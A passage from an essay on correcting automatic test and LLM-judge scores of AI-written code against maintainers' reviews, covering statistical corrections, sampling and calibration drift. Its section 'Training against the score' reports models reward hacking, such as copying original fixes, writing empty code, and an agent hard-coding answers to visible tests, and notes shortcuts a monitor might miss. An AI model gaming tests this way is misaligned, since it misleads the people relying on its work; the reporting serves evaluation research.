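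The formula can also give impossible answers. The tests in the example pass 39% of bad patches, so if only 35% of the 1,000 had passed, the estimate would be −7%. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of comments on scientific papers were similar, sets negative estimates to zero. GPT-5.4 was good at the task, with a J of 0.84, but its specificity was estimated from only 94 pairs, of which it got three wrong. If it marked 5% of pairs as similar, the corrected figure would be 2.2%, but it would be zero if GPT-5.4 had got five of the 94 wrong instead of three.

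Scores are harder to correct when the judge misses most defects. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an automatic check on AI agents that handle transactions. The check has a sensitivity of about 0.2, meaning it catches about 20% of defects. If it flags one case in ten, the true defect rate could be from 29% to 56%, depending on the check's exact error rates. If it flags nothing, its score can't be corrected.

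Even a fairly good score can make the estimate less precise. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the variance of the corrected rate as

$$\frac{1}{J^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{n}+\frac{(1-\theta)^2q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0}+\frac{\theta^2q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}\right],$$

where $p$ is the observed rate on $n$ unreviewed outputs, $q_1$ and $q_0$ are the sensitivity and specificity, and $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the numbers of good and bad outputs in the reviewed sample. For the example, the standard error is 7.8 points, so the company would do better to ignore the tests and report the plain result of its 100 reviews. The formula uses the reviews only to learn how the tests err, and throws away the fact that the maintainers accepted 38 out of 100.

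Lee and colleagues' analysis implies that when sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be at least 85% before the correction can beat the reviews alone. None of the seven model judges they tried on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers, was good enough. GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

In *Can Large Language Models Resolve Real Java Merge Conflicts?*, Shen (2026) compared a model judge with 292 human verdicts on proposed resolutions of merge conflicts. A merge conflict arises when two developers change the same lines in different ways, and somebody has to combine the versions. The judge accepted 117 of the 181 good resolutions and none of the 111 bad ones. It then accepted 27 of GPT-5.4's 49 resolutions of difficult conflicts, or 55%, which Shen reports as a lower bound.

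The formula would raise that 55% to 85%, with a 95% interval from about 62% to 100%. It would raise Gemini 3.5 Flash's 62% to 95%. However, the human reviewers had judged the output of older merging programs. When Shen checked the language models' resolutions for valid Java structure, five failed, and the judge had accepted four of those five. Its specificity on the models' code is therefore below 1, so the corrected figures are probably too high, and even the lower bound may be too high.

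### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoids the division by J. It takes the average automatic score on the unreviewed outputs and adds the average difference between the expert's verdict and the automatic score on the reviewed ones:

$$\hat\theta = \bar f_{\text{unreviewed}} + \left(\bar Y_{\text{reviewed}} - \bar f_{\text{reviewed}}\right).$$

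Here $f$ is 1 for a patch that passes the tests and $Y$ is 1 for a patch that the maintainers accept. In the example, this gives $0.60 + (0.38-0.60) = 0.38$. (Some versions average the automatic score over all the outputs, including the reviewed ones, which makes little difference when experts review only a small share.)

The standard error is 4.88 points, so the test results still haven't helped. *PPI++* (2023) deals with this by adding a tuning weight $\lambda$:

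$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \bar Y_{\text{reviewed}} + \lambda\left(\bar f_{\text{unreviewed}} - \bar f_{\text{reviewed}}\right).$$

With $\lambda = 0$, the estimate is the plain result of the reviews, and with $\lambda = 1$ it is the untuned correction.

The weight matters when the reviewed sample happens to be unusual. Suppose 70 of the 100 reviewed patches passed the tests, against 59% of the rest, and the maintainers accepted 42 of those 70 and two of the 30 that failed. The reviews alone would give an acceptance rate of 44%, which is probably too high because the sample contains too many passing patches. The untuned correction subtracts the full 11-point difference in pass rates and gives 33%. But replacing a failing patch with a passing one adds only a little over half an acceptance on average, because the maintainers also reject many passing patches. A weight of 0.5 subtracts half the difference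 and gives 38%.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, derive the variance and the best weight. With $m$ reviewed and $n$ unreviewed outputs, they are

$$\text{Var}(\hat\theta_\lambda) = \frac{\theta(1-\theta)}{m} + \lambda^2 p(1-p)\left(\frac1n+\frac1m\right) - \frac{2\lambda\,\text{Cov}(Y,f)}{m},$$

$$\lambda^* = \frac{n}{n+m}\cdot\frac{\text{Cov}(Y,f)}{\text{Var}(f)}.$$

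For a pass/fail score, the last fraction is the acceptance rate of passing patches minus that of failing patches. In the original sample, the maintainers accepted 60% of passing patches and 5% of failing ones, so the best weight is $0.9 \times 0.55$, or about 0.5.

| Method | Standard error | Equivalent number of plain reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews alone | 4.85 points | 100 |
| Correction from error rates | 7.8 points | 38 |
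| Prediction-powered inference, untuned | 4.88 points | 99 |
| Prediction-powered inference, $\lambda = 0.5$ | 4.13 points | 138 |

At 50 minutes per review, the 38 extra reviews would have taken about 32 hours.

For pass-or-fail scores, a simpler method gives nearly the same result. The company can calculate the acceptance rate separately for passing and failing patches and weight each rate by that group's share of the 1,000 patches, which gives $0.6 \times 60\% + 0.4 \times 5\% = 38\%$. Chen and colleagues prove that this method is equivalent to the tuned correction in large samples, and that no other standard method is more precise without further information about the patches.

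### Why the saving depends on correlation

The 900 unreviewed test results help only insofar as they predict what the maintainers would have said. If maintainers accepted passing and failing patches equally often, it wouldn't matter how many of the other 900 had passed, and the best weight would be zero. The formula for the saving, which appears in Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, uses the square of the correlation $\rho$ between the automatic score and the expert's verdict:

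$$m_{\text{effective}} = \frac{m}{1-\rho^2\left(1-\frac{m}{N}\right)},$$

where $N$ is the total number of outputs. In the example, $\rho$ is 0.56 and $\rho^2$ is 0.31. The value of 100 reviews out of 1,000 patches would change as follows with a better or worse score:

| Correlation | Squared correlation | 100 reviews are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.04 | 104 |
| 0.45 | 0.20 | 122 |
| 0.56 | 0.31 | 138 |
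| 0.63 | 0.40 | 156 |
| 0.77 | 0.60 | 217 |
| 0.90 | 0.81 | 369 |

With a correlation of 0.56, automatic scoring saves little more than a quarter of the reviews. Scoring more patches hardly helps. If the company ran its tests on a million patches, its 100 reviews would be as informative as about 145 reviews used alone, instead of 138.

Arawjo measured the gains in simulations with 1,000 outputs. On average, the reviews were worth about 1.6 times their number at a squared correlation of 0.4, and about 2.3 times at 0.6. At 0.2, the gain was only 6% in the worst case. Arawjo therefore recommends a squared correlation of at least 0.4 and advises against using a judge below 0.2. The tests in the example fall between these two values but are still worth using if the company has already run them.

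### What model judges have saved so far

For the code benchmark *DevBench* (2026), three people scored 450 code completions for relevance and helpfulness, and their average scores had a rank correlation of 0.81 with those of a model judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash. If the ordinary correlation is similar, using human scores for 100 of 1,000 completions to correct the judge's scores would give an average about as precise as human scores alone for 240. That is probably optimistic, because the researchers chose completions from across the range of scores. A sample with many very good and very bad completions produces a higher correlation than a random one, in which most may be middling.

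A helpful completion is also easier to recognise than a mergeable change. *MathlibPR* (2026) tested whether models could predict which pull requests maintainers of Mathlib, a library of computer-checked mathematics, had considered ready to merge. All of the code built successfully, but no model could reliably tell the pull requests considered ready from the others, even with access to the whole project. Using such a model as a judge would therefore save a company almost no reviews.

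Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, no correction of this kind can reduce the number of expert labels needed by more than half. In the formula above, that corresponds to a squared correlation of 0.5. The limit matters most for the newest models, since there may be no better model to judge them. The savings in the paper's experiments were even smaller.

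Chen and colleagues compared the corrections on votes from Chatbot Arena. They took three pairings of Claude Opus 4 with another model, each with 414 to 494 human votes, and used a random 10% of the votes to correct a model judge's verdicts on the rest. The judges were poor, with a J between 0.14 and 0.46. Over 1,000 random splits, the average widths of the 90% intervals for Claude's win rate were:

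| Method | Width of the interval |
|---|---|
| Correction from error rates | 76 to 96 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, untuned | 35 to 44 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, tuned | 27 to 30 points |

The tuned correction is clearly the best of the three. However, the usual formula for a proportion gives an interval only 23 to 26 points wide from the 41 to 49 human votes alone, so using the judges may not have saved any human work. The uncorrected verdicts would have been worse, since their intervals never contained the true win rate for several combinations of judge and pairing.

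A graded verdict from a judge can carry more information than a yes or no. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) applied a related correction to text classification, using the probability that a model assigned to each label rather than just the label. This reduced the number of human labels needed by a further 5.7% to 11.9% on one dataset. On another, with 150 labelled comments, the reduction was 5.7% with Claude Sonnet 5 and zero with a model called Luna. For tests, the equivalent would be the share that a patch passes, which might help distinguish a nearly correct patch from a useless one.

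### Very small samples

The tuned correction is never worse than the reviews alone if the reviewed sample is large enough, but it can be worse if the sample is small, because the weight is estimated from the reviews. Suppose the company's maintainers had reviewed only ten patches, and accepted four of the six that passed the tests and none of the four that failed. The difference between the two acceptance rates would be 0.67. If they had accepted one of the failing patches, the difference would fall to 0.42, so a single verdict would change how much the company relied on the other 990 test results.

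Arawjo cites earlier work in which prediction-powered inference was sometimes less accurate than using the human labels alone when there were very few labels. Arawjo's software, evalstats, therefore reports no corrected results with fewer than 15 labels, and Arawjo recommends at least 30 for each system being compared.

Even with a larger sample, the company needs separate reviewed patches for improving the judge's instructions. If it used the same 100 to improve the instructions and to correct the scores, the judge would agree with the maintainers more closely on those than on the other 900, and the correction would be too small.

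A judge that agrees well with people still needs correcting. Arawjo simulated comparisons between two equally good systems, in which a standard test should report a difference about 5% of the time. With an uncorrected judge that had a strong bias and a kappa of 0.81, the test reported a difference about 37% of the time. On rating scales, false findings were most common when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90. This can happen because a judge that slightly favours one system produces a small false difference, which looks more significant when there is less random noise in the judge's scores.

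### Choosing which outputs to review

So far the company has picked its 100 patches at random, which needs no adjustment but isn't the most efficient choice. The maintainers reject nearly all of the failing patches, so the company learns very little from having them review a 40th. Their decisions on passing patches are much harder to predict.

Stratified sampling fixes the number of reviews for each group. The most efficient split makes that number proportional to the group's size multiplied by the standard deviation of its verdicts. This product is $600 \times 0.49 = 294$ for the passing patches and $400 \times 0.22 = 88$ for the failing ones, so the company should review about 77 passing patches and 23 failing ones. The standard error falls from 4.13 to 3.9 points, which gives the 100 reviews an effective sample size of about 154.

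Because this sample has too many passing patches, the maintainers would accept about 47% of it. The company must correct for this by weighting the two acceptance rates by 0.6 and 0.4, as before, which brings the estimate back to 38%. The best split between passing and failing patches depends on acceptance rates that are unknown beforehand, but a rough guess from the first 20 or 30 reviews is good enough.

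Lee and colleagues have a similar rule for the correction from error rates. After a pilot with about ten good and ten bad outputs, the rule sets how many of each to use. This requires knowing which outputs are good before choosing them, so the rule would suit a collection of golden patches and code with planted bugs better than patches that nobody has read.

A company with two automatic scores can concentrate on the patches where they disagree. Suppose it also runs a model judge, which contradicts the tests on 300 of the 1,000 patches. The maintainers could review a random 60 of those 300 and a random 40 of the other 700. Each reviewed patch then stands for 5 patches in the first group and 17.5 in the second. If every patch $i$ has its own probability $\pi_i$ of being in the sample, the estimate is

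$$\hat\theta = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[g_i + \frac{R_i}{\pi_i}\left(Y_i-g_i\right)\right],$$

where $g_i$ is the predicted chance that the maintainers accept the patch, given its automatic scores, and $R_i$ is 1 if they reviewed it and 0 if they didn't.

Every patch needs some chance of being reviewed. If the company spent all 100 reviews on the disagreements, $\pi_i$ would be zero for the other 700 patches, and no weighting could correct the estimate. The company would miss any patch that breaks the product page but is approved by both the tests and the judge. Very small probabilities are also risky. A patch with a 1% chance of review represents 100 patches, so one surprising verdict can move the estimate by ten points.

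Concentrating reviews on disagreements also saves nothing unless the maintainers' verdicts are harder to predict there than elsewhere. If the maintainers nearly always side with the tests in those cases, the company can already predict most of their verdicts.

### METR's reviews as a sampling design

METR's 2026 study can be read as an extreme case of stratified sampling. The maintainers reviewed all 265 of the models' changes that passed the tests but only 31 that failed. For these particular attempts, the share they would merge is

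$$\frac{265\,a_{\text{pass}} + 210\,a_{\text{fail}}}{475},$$

where $a_{\text{pass}}$ and $a_{\text{fail}}$ are the acceptance rates in the two groups. Reviewing the whole first group removes its sampling error, so the uncertainty comes from the second group and from the maintainers' own inconsistency.

METR sensibly spent most of its 296 reviews on passing changes, though the rule above would have given about 70 to failing changes, not 31. A more serious problem is that METR didn't choose those 31 at random. Their probabilities of selection are unknown, so there is no correct way to weight them. A random sample of 40 failing changes would have been more useful. If the maintainers had rejected all 40, the 95% interval for $a_{\text{fail}}$ would have ended at about 9%, so failing changes could have narrowed the raw gap between tests and maintainers by at most four points.

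METR's main results set $a_{\text{fail}}$ to zero. An appendix instead uses a single rate for all five models, because 31 reviews were too few to estimate one for each. Either choice affects weaker models more, since more of their changes failed the tests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had 30 changes that passed, compared with 63 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. If maintainers would accept 10% of failing changes, the older model's raw score would rise by about 7 points and the newer one's by about 3. Setting $a_{\text{fail}}$ to zero may therefore slightly exaggerate the progress between them.

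### Errors that the experts share

All of these methods correct the automatic score towards the experts' verdicts, so any mistake the experts share also affects the corrected estimate. Suppose the company's maintainers read the code without running it and overlook a serious bug in 6 of the 36 passing patches they accept. Only 32% of the patches deserve to be merged, but the estimate is still 38%, with the same standard error of 4.13 points. Reviewing all 1,000 patches this way would make the estimate much more precise, but it would still be wrong.

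Using a model to supply some of the expert verdicts creates the same problem. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a set of 54 code samples for testing judges of code quality. Human experts scored 15 of them, and a model calibrated to those scores labelled the other 39. The model judges came from the same family as the labelling model, so they may share its mistakes, and their agreement with its labels would then hide those mistakes. Anyone correcting the judges' scores would have only 15 human verdicts, the minimum for Arawjo's software.

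Experts can check some of the ordinary reviewers' work. Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, propose a three-level correction. An automatic score covers every item, and two people label a random sample. An expert then decides the correct labels for a random part of that sample, in which items the two people disagreed on are more likely to be included. The expert's verdicts are used to correct the human labels, which are then used to correct the automatic score. Items the two people agreed on must also have some chance of reaching the expert, or nobody would discover the mistakes they share.

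In simulations and in tests on Wikipedia comments, this method had 10% to 17% less error than using the expert's verdicts alone, when the ordinary labels were informative. A company could use it by having several developers read 100 patches and asking a senior maintainer to judge 25 of them. The result would still depend on that maintainer's standards, because Chew and Williams define the correct label as the one the expert would give.

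## Whether a calibration holds for other models, projects and reviewers

The company in the previous section paid for 100 reviews of one model's patches. When a new model comes out, the company would like to run the tests again and reuse its existing correction, because another 100 reviews would take about 83 hours.

### What has to stay the same

Reusing a correction is safe only if outputs with the same automatic score are as likely to satisfy the experts in the new setting as in the old one. If $S$ is the automatic score and $Y$ is 1 when the experts accept an output, the assumption is

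$$P_{\text{new}}(Y=1 \mid S=s) = P_{\text{old}}(Y=1 \mid S=s) \quad \text{for every score } s.$$

The pass rate is free to change, as long as a pass means the same thing as before.

Suppose experts accept 60% of an old model's passing patches and 80% of a new one's, and reject every patch that fails. If both models pass the tests 60% of the time, experts would accept 36% of the old model's patches and 48% of the new one's. A correction calibrated on the old model would give 36% for both. Test scores can also rank the models in the wrong order. If the old model passed 70% of the time, it would score ten points higher than the new model, but experts would accept only 42% of its patches, compared with 48% of the new model's.

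Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, use a weaker assumption, which only has to hold on average:

$$E_{\text{new}}\left[Y - f(S)\right] = 0,$$

where $f(s)$ is the acceptance rate that the old reviews gave for score $s$. Errors at different scores can then cancel. That is enough for estimating the new model's overall acceptance rate, but not for judging its individual patches.

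A better model will tend to violate the first assumption even if the tests are as accurate as before. In the previous section's example, the tests passed 94.7% of the patches that maintainers would accept and 38.7% of those they would reject. Maintainers accepted 38% of all patches and 60% of the passing ones. If a new model raises the overall rate to 60% and the tests keep the same error rates, the share of passing patches that maintainers accept becomes

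$$\frac{0.6\times 0.947}{0.6\times 0.947 + 0.4\times 0.387} \approx 0.79.$$

If a new model writes fewer bad patches, fewer will pass the tests. The correction from error rates would handle this case properly, since it assumes only that the tests' sensitivity and specificity stay the same. A correction that carried over the old 60% would underestimate the new model. But sensitivity and specificity can also change, for instance if the new model's mistakes are harder for the tests to catch, so both corrections need checking.

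### From one project to another

METR's study gives some idea of how much the relationship varies between projects. The gap below is the difference between test scores and normalised maintainer scores, and a positive trend means the gap widened with newer models. Standard errors are in brackets.

| Project | Gap (points) | Trend (points a year) |
|---|---|---|
| scikit-learn | 18.3 (4.6) | −12.1 (10.0) |
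| Sphinx | 23.3 (4.1) | +21.4 (7.6) |
| pytest | 43.1 (5.2) | +23.7 (10.5) |
| All three | 24.2 (2.7) | +9.6 (5.5) |

If pytest's developers had corrected their test scores with scikit-learn's 18 points, they would have overestimated the maintainers' score by about 25 points.

The trends for scikit-learn and Sphinx have opposite signs, although scikit-learn's 95% interval, about −32 to +8 points a year, is compatible with no change. Someone who had studied only Sphinx would have concluded that tests were rapidly becoming less trustworthy, but there is no sign of this in the scikit-learn data.

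The three projects are a quarter of the 12 in SWE-bench Verified. METR found that the models' test scores on tasks from these projects are close to their scores on the whole benchmark. This suggests that the tasks are of typical difficulty, but it doesn't show that maintainers of the other nine projects would accept the same share of passing patches.

All of these projects are also mature and widely used, as are the 36 "flagship" repositories whose maintainers wrote the FrontierCode tasks for Lu and colleagues. A small company's internal tool probably has looser rules about documentation and style, so its developers might accept many patches that scikit-learn's maintainers would send back. But the tool may also have fewer tests, which would make a pass weaker evidence that the code works. I can't say which effect would be larger at a particular company.

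Calibrations of model judges can also transfer poorly. *Human-Residual Steering* (2026) fitted corrections on one set of human ratings and applied them to others, including ratings of summaries and conversations. On average, the transferred corrections beat the raw judge but did much worse than corrections fitted on the new ratings. The paper's own method had an average error of 0.850 when transferred and 0.473 when fitted on the new ratings, where zero is perfect. The experiment was preliminary, and some transfers between similar criteria lost almost no accuracy.

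### Is the gap widening?

METR's overall trend of 9.6 points a year seems to support the idea that tests are becoming less trustworthy with each generation of models, though METR calls the evidence weak. If tests were becoming less trustworthy, every old correction would soon be too small.

The 95% interval for the trend runs from about −1 to +20 points a year, and it treats the five models as fixed. When METR left out GPT-5, which wasn't a leading model on this benchmark when it came out, the trend fell to 4.1 points a year with a standard error of 12.1. That result is consistent with anything from a rapid narrowing to a rapid widening.

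The gap in percentage points between the pass rate and the maintainers' acceptance rate can also grow when maintainers reject the same share of passing changes. METR's maintainers rejected about 45% of passing changes, after adjustment for the golden patches. Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed on 30 of the 95 issues, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released 15 months later, passed on 63. If maintainers rejected 45% of each model's passing changes, the gap would grow from about 14 points to about 30, or more than 12 points a year, even though the same correction would work for both models. METR's estimate of 9.6 points a year is slightly lower, so it is no evidence that maintainers reject a larger share of passing changes from newer models.

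METR also translated the scores into time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a person needs, at which the model succeeds on half of its attempts. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 it was about 50 minutes based on the tests and 8 minutes based on the maintainers' judgments. METR couldn't tell which measure was growing faster, because the interval for the difference in their doubling times ran from −158 to +2 months.

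Changing a model's harness, the software that lets it run commands and edit files, can also change how well it performs. Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports that GPT-5.4-nano scored 37.4% with a plain command line and 52.1% with OpenAI's Codex. GPT-5.4-mini scored 38.3% and 50.7%, so the harness changed which model scored higher. These are only test scores, but I expect the harness to affect maintainers' opinions of the code too, so anyone reporting a calibration should state both the model and the harness.

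### Training against the score

A score can stop reflecting code quality sooner when a model is trained to raise it, because the model may learn to do so without writing better code.

In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team (2026) trained the model Qwen-Turbo on software repairs and used tests to assign the reward. The team had already removed later commits from the projects' histories and cut off the internet for tasks that didn't need it. In a second training run, a monitor also read the log of each attempt and reduced the reward for suspicious shortcuts, such as looking up the original fix online. The table shows the results on three benchmarks. The first column counts all passes, with or without a flagged shortcut.

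| Benchmark and training | Passed the tests | Passed with no flagged shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, tests only | 77.8% | 36.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified, tests and monitor | 65.7% | 65.0% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual, tests only | 74.5% | 50.7% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual, tests and monitor | 67.2% | 66.3% |
| SWE-bench Pro, tests only | 54.0% | 33.4% |
| SWE-bench Pro, tests and monitor | 50.4% | 50.3% |

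On all three benchmarks, the tests favour the model that relied more on shortcuts. In the run without a monitor, the pass rate stayed high while the share of clean passes fell sharply late in training, so a correction estimated early in the run would have been badly wrong by the end.

A patch that an agent copied from the original project may be good enough to merge. Maintainers who saw only the code would accept it, so their verdicts wouldn't reveal the copying. This matters when a company gives the model a bug that nobody has fixed yet, because there is no patch to copy. The monitored figures may also be too good, because the team used the same monitor to penalise shortcuts and to measure them. The model might have learned shortcuts that the monitor doesn't recognise, though the team kept updating the monitor to catch new ones.

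Models can also exploit a measure of quality that replaces the tests. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of methods for improving generated code, describes a model that learned to write empty code or comments when training rewarded only code quality. The Qwen Team found that when a model judge graded web pages by their source code and screenshots, the model generating the pages wrote longer and longer code to raise its score. A judge that clicked through the working page didn't have this effect.

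An agent can also fit its code to the tests while it works, without further training. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 large programming tasks, such as writing a database or an operating system kernel. The agents could run a set of tests that checked each feature separately. A hidden set then checked the same features in combination, as a real user would need them. Nearly every agent scored almost perfectly on the visible tests, but scores on the hidden tests varied widely. One agent had written a 2,900-line "compiler" that just stored the answers to the visible tests.

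Zhao and colleagues call the whole difference between the two scores reward hacking, which seems too strong, because an agent can build each feature in good faith and still fail to make the features work together. The agent's motive doesn't matter, though, to someone who wants to reuse a correction.

Stronger models had smaller differences between the visible and hidden scores, which is another reason to doubt that tests necessarily become less trustworthy as models improve. The differences were bigger for larger programs, and at the 90th percentile they grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in code size. Companies tend to give better models bigger jobs, so the two effects may partly cancel out.

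### FrontierCode 1.1 and 2.0

The standard can change as well as the model. Cognition published scores for eight models on two versions of FrontierCode, which grades changes against maintainers' written criteria:

| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
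| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 24.6 |

Scores fell by 20 points on average, but subtracting 20 from every old score would put Claude Opus 5.5 about 11 points too low and SWE-2 about 6 points too high. The ranking changed less, with a rank correlation of 0.83. The main exception is SWE-2, Cognition's own model, which dropped from third to sixth.

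The tasks changed at the same time as the criteria became stricter, so the apparent weaknesses in SWE-2's code may not be due to the criteria alone. Version 2.0 draws on 55% more repositories, and its reference solutions change 67% more files and 89% more lines. It also adds security patches and speed improvements.

A rough estimate of the stricter criteria's effect treats the scores as simple pass rates and assumes that every blocking criterion is equally hard and independent of the others. With 43% more blockers, a pass rate of $p$ would become $p^{1.43}$, so Claude Opus 5.5 would fall from 54.6% to 42%, and SWE-2 from 50% to 37%. The extra blockers could then account for all of Opus 5.5's actual fall but only half of SWE-2's. The rest of SWE-2's fall could come from the larger tasks, or from its training having suited the older ones. In practice, a change that fails one blocker is more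 likely to fail others, so the extra blockers probably explain less than this.

Cognition could find out by grading the existing solutions to the old tasks against stricter criteria. Maintainers would have to write the criteria, but the models wouldn't have to solve the tasks again. Until somebody does this, it's safest to treat the versions as separate benchmarks, as Epoch AI does.

### Reviewers whose standards change

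Cognition at least announced its new standards. Reviewers can become stricter without anyone noticing, including themselves.

The best evidence comes from members of the public rather than maintainers. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied 1.26 million votes on Chatbot Arena between May 2023 and August 2024, using only pairs of models that stayed the same throughout. Voters didn't know which models they were judging, and could vote that both answers were bad. For the same pair of models, the share of "both bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, against an average share of 17.1%.

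The same voters became harsher over time, and people who arrived later were harsher from their first vote. People may instead have asked harder questions. The voting records don't include the questions, so this is difficult to rule out completely, but the share also rose by 1.30 points a month for easy English prompts with no follow-up messages.

Voters' preferences between the two models were much steadier. In 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner didn't change. If maintainers behave the same way, a comparison between two models will stay valid for longer than an acceptance rate. Maintainers might be steadier than Arena voters, since projects like scikit-learn have written checklists, but nobody seems to have measured this.

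METR expects open-source standards to shift as agents write and review more code. Maintainers might become stricter if agents overwhelm them with pull requests, or more lenient if they expect another agent to maintain the code later.

*Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) found that people revised their grading criteria in response to the outputs they were grading, and called this criteria drift. A new model with unfamiliar faults might therefore lead a panel to care about something it had never considered.

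A panel from one company or field also limits how widely a calibration applies, however large the panel is. The Qwen Team collected 125,528 sessions in which senior engineers worked with a coding assistant, but all the engineers worked for the same company. Another million sessions would give a better picture of what those engineers want, but little evidence of what a hospital or a games studio would accept.

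### More code than a reviewer can check

Reviewers may also keep the same standards but apply them less accurately because a new model's bugs are harder to find. In the earlier example, experts accepted 60% of the old model's passing patches and 80% of the new one's. Suppose that half of each model's passing patches contain a serious bug, and that the experts accept every sound patch. If they miss 20% of the old model's bugs, they accept 60% of its patches. If they miss 60% of the new model's subtler bugs, they accept 80% of its patches, even though those patches are just as likely to contain a serious bug.

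This is more likely when the code is long. The reference solutions in SpecBench average 19,500 lines. At 500 lines an hour, a developer would need a full working week to read one. A reviewer with 50 minutes would have to look at a small part and trust the rest, so the verdict would depend heavily on whether the code looks tidy.

For work of this size, a calibration needs experts who have enough time or can run hidden tests like those in SpecBench. Researchers could also plant known bugs in some of the patches and count how many the reviewers find. This would estimate how often reviewers miss a bug, provided the planted bugs are about as hard to find as the model's own.

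### What it costs to check again

The most reliable defence is to review a fresh sample for each new model or project. A small sample is enough to detect a big change. If a company knows from many earlier reviews that maintainers accept 60% of passing patches, reviewing a random 42 passing patches from the new model would give it an 80% chance of detecting a rise in acceptance to 80%. At 50 minutes each, the reviews would take 35 hours, less than a maintainer spends on a single FrontierCode task. Detecting a rise to 70% with the same probability would take about 181 reviews, or 151 hours.

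Landesberg and Narayan tested this approach on 4,961 Chatbot Arena prompts. They fitted a correction to one model's answers and checked it on four other systems. It held for three but failed for the fourth, which they had instructed to be unhelpful and whose corrected scores were too high by 0.31 on average. The experiment is a limited guide for code review, because they used GPT-5 in place of an expert and a deliberately unhelpful model is easy to detect.

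Their rule keeps the old correction if the check finds no significant error, which is risky with a small sample. With only 20 reviews, the company would miss a change from 60% to 80% more than half the time. It would be better to decide beforehand how large an error is tolerable, and to keep the correction only if the whole confidence interval is within that limit.

If the check fails, the company can use the same reviews to start a new correction. If maintainers accept 34 of the 42 patches, the new acceptance rate is 81%, give or take 12 points. *Human-Residual Steering* found that for a simple correction of a model judge, 100 ratings from the new setting worked nearly as well as the full data.

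Having maintainers review some old patches again, without telling them the patches are old, can reveal drift in their standards as well as carelessness. The company could include a few in every new batch and see whether their acceptance rate changes. On Chatbot Arena, Chen and colleagues used votes on other models to estimate how much harsher voters had become each month. Subtracting that estimate reduced the average rise in "both are bad" votes from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) similarly corrected researchers' ratings by subtracting the change in each person's rating of an unchanged idea.

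If maintainers change their verdicts on 30% of the old patches, the company needs about 56 old patches to have an 80% chance of detecting a 20-point shift. Reviewing these again adds 47 hours to each round of monitoring. The maintainers may also recognise patches they have seen before, as METR worried they might with the golden patches. If they have become stricter because the project's needs have changed, the company should correct for the shift only when comparing models over time, and use the current standard when deciding what to merge.

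The project's merge rate would be easy to track, but it depends on much more than quality and could fall simply because the maintainers are busy. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026) compared about 6,600 pull requests by people with 33,600 by agents, and found that characteristics of the submitter had the most influence on the outcome for both groups. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) summarises earlier work which found that most rejections of agents' pull requests involved reviewers abandoning the review, duplicates, or failing builds and tests.

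The remaining defence is to limit the claim to the models, projects and reviewers in the sample. This takes no reviewing time but makes the result less useful. METR's finding covers four maintainers of three projects and five models from 2024 and 2025. A company choosing a model in December 2026 wants to know about a different model and its own code. A claim about maintainers in general would need something like the 12 maintainers and 360 reviews suggested earlier, which would take about 300 hours, and the company would still have to check each new model.
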